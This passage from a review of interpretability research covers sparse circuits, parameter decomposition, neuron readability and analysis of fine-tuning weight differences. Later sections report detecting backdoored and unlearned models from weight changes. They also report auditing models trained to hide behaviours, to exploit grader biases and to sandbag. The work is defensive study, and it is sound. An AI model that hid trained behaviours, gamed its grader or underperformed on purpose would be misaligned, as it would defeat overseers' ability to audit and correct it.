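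The two neurons and the two coordinates inside the head have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Someone who didn't know the task might therefore still find the circuit by following the weights. That would be much harder for the circuit that counts nested brackets, because its six main coordinates have 283 connections, and parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217.

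The bracket circuit provides a good test of the reading, though. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket, two brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model should therefore fail to close long nested lists properly. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model and dense models of similar ability did fail this way. They could also make the model close a flat list as if it were nested by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it.

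These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce a frontier model or to explain one fully.

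Researchers have started trying to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" at every layer that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of predicting a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

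### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on simple English stories and mostly confirmed the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, though on the third only two of the sparse models did. The circuits also looked readable, but several did not match what the full model was doing.

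Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that the model had no reason to contain. The original task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, a pairing that makes no sense in English. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 units compared with about 10 for the real task. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence that the model itself performs the task.

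Other pruned circuits solved a real task, but differently from the full model. When the full model chooses between "he" and "she", one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. This still works because the only values left in the circuit are large at names and tiny elsewhere. Some units also changed their meaning. For example, one unit responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned one.

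The most serious failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. On those sentences, a circuit can succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

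Gao and colleagues showed that their circuits were sufficient for the task and that the full model needed them, but neither test shows that a unit does the same job in the circuit as in the full model. Pruning can switch off units whose effects cancelled in the full model, until the few that remain happen to give the right answer. The final normalisation can also help a pruned circuit give the right answer by scaling up whatever small signal is left. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

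Drori blames the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. The problem may also be worse in Drori's circuits than in the original ones from Gao and colleagues. Drori set pruned units to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have needed about 100 units for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

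### Describing when a single weight matters

Pruning starts from a task that somebody chose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead started from single weights and asked where in ordinary text each one matters. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a body of text, and record how much its prediction changes at each position.
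2. Take the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side. Ask a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, to write a short Python function that picks out such positions. Repeat this to get 100 candidates.
3. Score each candidate by switching the weight on only where the function returns "true", and then only where it returns "false".

If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ its loss with the weight zeroed everywhere, and $L_f$ its loss with the weight active only where the function is true, then

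$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Swapping "true" and "false" in the formula gives a second number, the inverse. Suppose that zeroing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring the weight only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, and restoring it only everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.3409. Recovery is then 0.9 and the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse, which are both 0.9 here.

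A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. Without the second condition, a function that always returned "true" would score perfectly. A function that picks half the positions at random would score about 0.5. One weight in the sparse Python model passed with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. Its function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

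A function might still describe accidents of the text that the language model saw when writing it. The researchers therefore scored each chosen function again on new text. In the strictest test they used ten new samples and required the average score to pass reliably. The percentages below are for nonzero weights in the feed-forward layers:

| Model | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten |
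|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These figures come from the July 2026 version of the study. According to its abstract, 12 to 31% of weights in the sparse models are interpretable, a range that matches neither column. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the test on a single new text. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they differ only in sparsity. On the strictest test, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights is about six times the dense model's.

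Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that most parameters of a sparse model have an explanation, but they include all the zeros, which need no explanation. Most of the nonzero weights failed the test, even in the sparse models. The weights with large effects did better, and about a quarter of them passed reliably.

Some failures reflect the limits of the test. The functions mostly look at one token or its immediate neighbours, so they cannot easily express an idea such as "the subject of the sentence". One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when functions could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Even when a weight passes, its description covers only when the weight matters and leaves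 out what it computes.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Unlike sparse training, parameter decomposition can be applied to a model that has already been trained in the usual way. It tries to split the model's weights into pieces that each do one job. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* explains that if a prompt doesn't require knowing that Paris is the capital of France, it should be possible to remove that knowledge from the weights without changing the answer.

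Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, at Goodfire, an interpretability company. It develops two earlier methods, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition (APD and SPD), which researchers had tested mainly on toy models. VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder $\Delta$:

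$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix that measures how far the input points along one direction, $v_c$, and writes that amount of another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition. Rotating the residual stream would rotate the pieces too, so they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

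Any matrix of rank two or more has endlessly many such splits. The 2-by-2 identity matrix, for example, is the sum of two pieces along the axes, but also of two pieces along the diagonals. VPD chooses among them by training the pieces to meet several demands at once:

1. A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, so that as few pieces as possible count as needed.
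2. The method then weakens the pieces that the model supposedly doesn't need. If a piece has an estimate of $g$, one may multiply it by any number from $g$ to 1. A piece with an estimate of 1 must stay as it is, while a piece with an estimate of 0 may disappear, stay, or anything in between.
3. The weakened model must still give nearly the same predictions as the original. VPD checks this with random multipliers and with multipliers that an adversary chooses, using gradients to make the error as large as possible.
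4. An extra penalty on pieces that the model needs often encourages the method to separate unrelated jobs.

SPD used only random multipliers. The adversary matters because pieces can cancel each other. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that removes all the "unneeded" pieces together could count both as unneeded. The adversary can remove just one, which moves the logit by 5 and exposes the mistake.

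### What the pieces do

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a model with 67 million weights, four layers and six heads per layer. They left out the embedding and unembedding, so the method split about 28 million weights in 24 matrices. It used about 10,000 pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each token. In separate runs, they gave VPD between half and four times as many pieces, and the number it used hardly changed, which suggests that this number depends on the model and not on the researchers' settings.

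The reconstruction is imperfect. The original model has a loss of 2.71, while keeping only the pieces with an estimate above zero gives a loss of 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

In the second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. VPD found one query piece and one key piece that produce this behaviour and are needed at nearly every token. Both pieces have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced the layer's attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had little effect. The behaviour therefore comes from a pair of pieces spread over most of the layer's heads, and studying only the previous-token head would miss part of it.

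The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks. Together they make several heads attend to the last such boundary, some a few tokens back and others much further. A third pair, which connects verbs like "is" to an earlier "it", is mainly in one head, so not every computation is spread across heads.

Braun and colleagues also traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 58.6%. Searching without an adversary for the fewest pieces that would produce "her", they found six. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to "lost" by favouring a pronoun. The six pieces alone gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, higher than the full model did. But when an adversary could partly restore the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.05%, because the six leave out whatever keeps competing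 predictions down.

A search with an adversary kept 150 pieces, and "her" still had a probability of 44.3% under attack. In their post about the paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks. This fits Drori's finding that pruning sparse models produced small circuits that worked for the wrong reasons.

### Editing a piece by hand

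If a piece has one job, editing the piece should change that job and little else. Braun and colleagues chose a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely to colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with the direction for the token "o", and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them, so the result shows that such an edit is possible but not how often it would work.

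VPD has other limits. The predictions differed from the original model's by an average of 0.83 nats after 20 steps of the adversary's attack and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of "unneeded" pieces still matter a great deal. Braun and colleagues do not know how much resistance to attack to require, because a strong enough adversary can also exploit random interference and make a correct split look wrong. Tracing information between pieces shows which ones influence each other, but does not give an algorithm that can run without the model.

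Another objection, from a reader of the researchers' post, is that VPD favours pieces the model needs at only a few tokens, but the mechanisms that matter most, such as one for sustained deception, might be active at many.

### The case for reading neurons directly

VPD and much of the work before it are based on the assumption that a network's own neurons are poor units. Cammarata challenged this assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He had co-authored "Zoom In", which helped popularise the idea that networks pack unrelated things into the same neurons, and he now argues that the field, himself included, misread the evidence.

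Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that early researchers studied closely, were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with a single neuron for many kinds of car, whereas they should have been the most jumbled if networks combine unrelated things when they run out of room.

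Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known circuit in "Zoom In", where a car feature appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. The original explanation was that the network stored the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions may have acquired them one step at a time, a process that Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

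Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job. Recursive generalization also makes it easier to find a link between jobs that look unrelated, so it needs a test that it could fail.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier than telling apart similar passages. They also found that some neurons serve several unrelated functions.

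A model with readable neurons can still be too large to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study did not test the 90% claim, because it did not check whether neurons have one main job.

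Other work supports parts of the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons' outputs instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and it promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so facts are rarely stored in a single neuron.

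Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could remain in the residual stream, as Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. One of her reasons is that VPD, which she worked on, found fewer live pieces in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. The harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer model of Turner and colleagues supports separating the two cases, because it involves no neuron. Neurons also connect to each other through the residual stream, so the virtual weights between them could include interference even if every neuron had exactly one function.

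## Reading what fine-tuning changed

Someone who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each weight matrix, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones cancels out anything that fine-tuning left unchanged, which removes most of what makes a whole model hard to read. The two versions normally also share arbitrary properties, such as the rotation of the residual stream. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their backdoor detector on the fine-tuned weights alone, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

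Subtracting one model's weights from another's makes sense only if one model descends from the other. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its base model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00, meaning that the two sets of weights were unrelated. A different release of the base model gave 0.995. The difference between the unrelated models still looked like a normal fine-tuning change by the usual statistics, so checking the similarity first is worthwhile. A change to one model's weights that leaves its outputs the same could also spoil the comparison.

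### Splitting a change into directions

Suppose that fine-tuning changes a layer with two inputs and two outputs by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.12 & 0.09 \\ 0.16 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix} = 0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the matrix multiplies a column of inputs. This is a rank-one matrix, and it has an input direction (0.8, 0.6), an output direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 0.25. If the input is (0.8, 0.6), the change adds 0.25 times the output direction, or (0.15, 0.20), to the layer's output. If the input is (−0.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to the input direction, the change adds nothing and the layer behaves as it did before. Looking for the largest entry, 0.16, would suggest a link from the first input to the second output and miss the pattern.

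A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into pieces of this kind:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The input directions $v_i$ are at right angles to each other, as are the output directions $u_i$, and the strengths $\sigma_i$ (the singular values) run from largest to smallest. If the strengths all differ, the decomposition is unique, apart from flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together. But the directions a model learns need not be at right angles. If fine-tuning taught it two behaviors with overlapping directions, the decomposition would mix them.

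A LoRA of rank 8 has at most eight nonzero strengths per matrix, however large the matrix. Fine-tuning that updates every weight has no such limit, and whether its changes are "low-rank" depends on the measure of rank. If the change to a matrix has one strength of 10 and a hundred strengths of 1, its rank is 101, the number of nonzero strengths. Its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest square, is 200/100, or 2.

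Altaf applied both kinds of measure to Qwen2.5-0.5B after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. About 97% of the possible directions had at least 1% of the top direction's strength, compared with 99.6% for pure noise. But by stable rank, the change was 4.5 times more concentrated than noise. The top direction accounted for 4.2% of the sum of squares, compared with 0.6% for noise, and most of the rest was spread across many weak directions. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two differently trained versions of a model with 32 billion weights and found that the ten strongest directions of each difference accounted for 10 to 19% of it. Reading only the top few directions of a full fine-tune therefore leaves out most of the change.

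A concentrated change doesn't show that the model learned anything sensible, either. Altaf also trained the model on Wikipedia articles with their words in random order, and this produced the most concentrated change, with 9% of its sum of squares in a single direction.

### Whether a bigger change means more learning

The overall size of a weight difference is a poor measure of learning. Altaf added random numbers to the matrices of the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real change from its developer's post-training. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real change raised it to 64.5%.

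In a second experiment, Altaf used DPO, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. A control run used almost the same training, but Altaf swapped the labels on a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on real labels favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, about the level of guessing. Yet the two weight differences had the same size and nearly the same stable rank. Their directions did differ, with a cosine similarity of 0.084 between two runs with real labels and 0.040 between a real run and the control.

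The size of a weight change also predicts side effects poorly. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested what predicts how much of an old task a small image network forgets when it learns a new one. Three measures of the size of the weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities moved on the new task, explained 96%.

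### Why reinforcement learning seems to change so few weights

Another tempting measure is the number of weights that changed. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, a category in which they included DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread evenly over nearly all the matrices, and the changes were close to full rank by a simple count.

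Reinforcement learning appeared to change only a small subnetwork. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with all the other weights frozen, they got almost the same model, and it was at least as accurate on the tasks they tested. They suggested that few weights changed because the training used text to which the model already assigned high probability, which requires little change. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

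Part of the result came from how they counted unchanged weights. They treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could grow by 5%, a change of 0.000005, and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight and tested a newer set of models. It still found more unchanged weights after reinforcement learning (36 to 92%) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.6 to 18.8%).

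The number format explains much of that gap. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.05, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00012 before it rounds to a different value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) studied training with a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning. With the Adam optimiser, one step moves a weight by roughly that amount, so it takes about 40 steps in the same direction to change the stored number. These steps can add up if training keeps a more precise copy of the weights, but if it keeps only the bfloat16 numbers, each step is lost to rounding.

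Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the gradients were nonzero at each step, even though about 99% of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value from one step to the next. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning in float32, a more precise format, and got models that performed identically but had almost no unchanged weights. Altaf saw the same effect in experiments that trained only on fixed texts. In a first round that stored weights in bfloat16, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed.

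Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the pattern but argue that it isn't the whole cause, because the visible changes recur at the same positions. They compared five models trained from the same starting weights by reinforcement learning on different data. In pairs of these models, 55 to 60% of the positions in a middle layer that changed in either model changed in both, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance. Small weights were more likely to change, and the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions were less likely to change. When they rotated a layer's weights before training, the overlap between that layer's changes and those from an ordinary run fell to chance.

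They conclude that the original model's structure steers the changes, but these tests don't fully separate that explanation from rounding. Bfloat16 numbers are closer together near zero, so a small step is more likely to change a small weight than a large one, and rotating a layer changes which of its weights are small.

The count also depends on things that have little to do with what the model learned. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent performs competitively with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, while leaving far more weights unchanged. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the share of unchanged weights fell as reinforcement learning went on, while accuracy went up and down.

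### Using the new directions as detectors

The directions of a weight difference are more informative than its size or the number of changed weights. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on various kinds of pictures and decomposed the weight changes into directions. When the pictures were photographs of flowers, the strongest directions matched phrases such as "alpine flowers". A language model classified most of the directions as relevant to the training topic.

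Zhong and Raghunathan turned such directions into an alarm in "Watch the Weights". Their method works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model and decompose the differences for two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs to the residual stream. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the model's internal vector and each direction, and record the highest and lowest values.
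3. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the ranges cover more conversations. Among $n$ similar conversations, the latest has a 1 in $n$ chance of having the highest value for a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

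They tested the method on backdoored models and on "unlearned" ones, which were given training meant to remove knowledge or suppress harmful output. The table gives the share of relevant conversations the method had flagged by the end of the model's answer, and the share of ordinary conversations it flagged by mistake.

| Model | Flagged correctly | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
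| Backdoor by LoRA, several triggers in one model | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, 45 models | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor by poisoned reinforcement learning, 5 models | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned: Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned: hazardous biology and hacking (Zephyr-RMU) | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned: harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The range of 93% to 100% that Zhong and Raghunathan report for backdoors excludes the model at 66.7%. They attribute that result to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations, and report a much better result with other words. On the five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, a competing method that doesn't use the model's internals detected between 0.3% and 32% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2%.

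Even a low false-positive rate can swamp an operator. At 0.5%, a million conversations containing ten attacks would produce about 5,000 false alarms.

The weights supply the direction, but only activations can show when the model uses it, so the alarm can detect a trigger only once somebody types it. Finding out what a direction means also requires activations. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

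The absence of a direction for a topic is weaker evidence about what the fine-tuning data contained. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% of samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but no description of OLMo's directions mentioned politics.

Removing a direction from the activations tests whether that direction affects behaviour. For an activation vector $a$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, this means replacing $a$ with $a - (a\cdot u)\,u$. In Zephyr-RMU, steering along such directions restored 76.9% of the original model's score on hazardous biology questions, so the unlearning had hidden much of that knowledge without erasing it. This kind of intervention had the least effect on the Harry Potter model.

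### Training a model to describe its own change

Someone still has to interpret a list of directions. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain in words what weight differences mean, using a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. Their system learns from thousands of weight differences with known answers, unlike a general language model asked to spot a poisoned one.

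To make these examples, the researchers fine-tuned copies of one base model, each with a rank-one LoRA. Each copy learned to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a code whose first three digits were right. They then trained one further LoRA, the adapter, to make any copy it was added to correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies, without changing the copies themselves, and tested it on another 100 with new topics.

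A language model compared each answer with the true topic and scored it from 1 (hardly related) to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly without the adapter and 1.38 for guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. Guessing from 20 questions did about as well as the adapter only when each question included the secret code. The adapter also scored 4.66 when an invisible character at the start of the prompt replaced the code, although its training had not included that kind of trigger.

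In a second task, each copy learned from 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, and a separate adapter had to produce the headline. On Qwen3-4B, this news adapter scored 4.22, compared with 1.00 for asking directly. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on headlines and the news adapter only 1.22 on topics, so each had learned to report just one kind of change.

The adapters also failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and the adapters got none of 100 right on any of five models. The researchers suspect this task is inherently harder because an adapter may only have to set off a version of the hidden behaviour to name the topic, but would have to run the model's trigger check backwards to name the code. The researchers also leave open whether the adapter interprets the weights themselves or the activations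 those weights produce.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results in *Introspection Adapters* by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training examples. They tested an adapter on 56 AuditBench models, which have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An automated investigator with access to the adapter made ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. In another model, trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded its answers, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 implanted behaviours but never the goal behind them.

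The reports can also be false. Shenoy and colleagues looked for claims of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Their adapter produced such claims in 33.0% of responses from two models that did sandbag, but also in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that did not.

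## Giving raw weights to a language model to interpret

Goel and colleagues had to train an adapter before a model could describe its own weight difference. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model can interpret a whole network's weights without such training. They printed the weights of small networks as text, gave them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and asked in plain language what the networks did. They also had Astra repair networks and write new ones, and they called all of this weight-space programming.

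In some experiments Astra had only the printed numbers. In others it could write Python code to analyse the weights, or see part of what happened when the network ran. These are the experiments that asked it to interpret a trained network:

| Task | Weights | Code allowed | Running the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game that a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 networks |
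| Name the shape that an image generator draws | 23,824 | No | No | 3 of 3 networks |
| Name a text model's training language | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 6 of 6 attempts, on 3 models |
| Find the text model's copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | Exact in 3 of 3 models |
| Pick the sycophantic model from a pair | 270 million each | Yes | No | 0 of 4 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million each | Yes | Up to 16 texts, attention only | 3 of 3 pairs |

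Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the announcement blurs these conditions. Takehi and colleagues begin with what Astra can tell "just by looking at the raw weights", then present their most publicised result, an edit that raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra was allowed to use code in every experiment on a language model, and for this edit it wrote Python and ran the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Honnibal regards reading raw weights and editing a model with the help of code and test runs as separate techniques, so success with one is little evidence for the other.

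A successful edit doesn't confirm the explanation behind it. Astra found that Qwen often repeated itself until it ran out of space, traced this to one direction that two layers write, and subtracted that direction. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude changed the output layer instead of that direction, and the score rose from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%.

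### The first layer of a game network is nearly a picture

The four game networks play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell has five inputs, which the prompt labelled as agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and previous frame. These 500 inputs feed 32 first-layer units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights start from a known place on the board and a known kind of object.

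Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned this layer into pictures with three lines of Python. For the cell at $(x, y)$ and input type $c$, the code computes the norm of the 32 weights that leave that input:

$$m_{xyc} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{32} w_{xyc,i}^2}$$

Heatmaps of these norms show Breakout's paddle as a line along the bottom row and Pac-Man's corridors as a maze. Goedecke thinks anyone who saw the maps without titles could name at least three of the games. He didn't test this on people, and one commenter disagreed that the maps are so obvious. Astra did the arithmetic without a calculator, which Goedecke considers superhuman mental arithmetic but not superhuman research.

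The maps look like this because training never strengthens the weights of a cell where nothing appears, just as with the blank edge pixels in Han and colleagues' digit network. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each map as close to a record of where one kind of object appeared.

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, began a three-day replication the day after the announcement. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, which keeps every value but destroys the picture, both models did no better than chance. Their answers therefore depended on how the weights were arranged, though this doesn't show whether they needed anything beyond the first layer.

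To find out, the team trained networks on three other games and asked Astra about each one three times. Astra recovered the layout every time but mostly missed the rules:

- In Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in every run, but thought that the agent collects moles by stepping on them. It took the hitting action for one that the agent avoids.
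- In a reversed Space Invaders, the agent is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while the ship shoots at it. Astra described the asteroid's movements almost exactly, never noticed that the ship fires the hazards, and called the game Frogger.
- In a shooting game, the agent stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets. In one run Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the agent, and guessed that they shoot. In the other two it thought the agent catches the targets.

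An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained much less, used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six and called the game a treasure hunt, so it was not just filling in a remembered layout. The correct guess about shooting also went beyond the picture. But an auditor would mainly want to know what a network's actions do, and Astra was only occasionally right about that.

The size of the networks may explain part of this. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra, without tools, interpreted networks of 353 weights reliably but those of 3,457 weights less well. Following a whole calculation through 17,253 weights would be even harder.

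### Copying heads, languages and flattery

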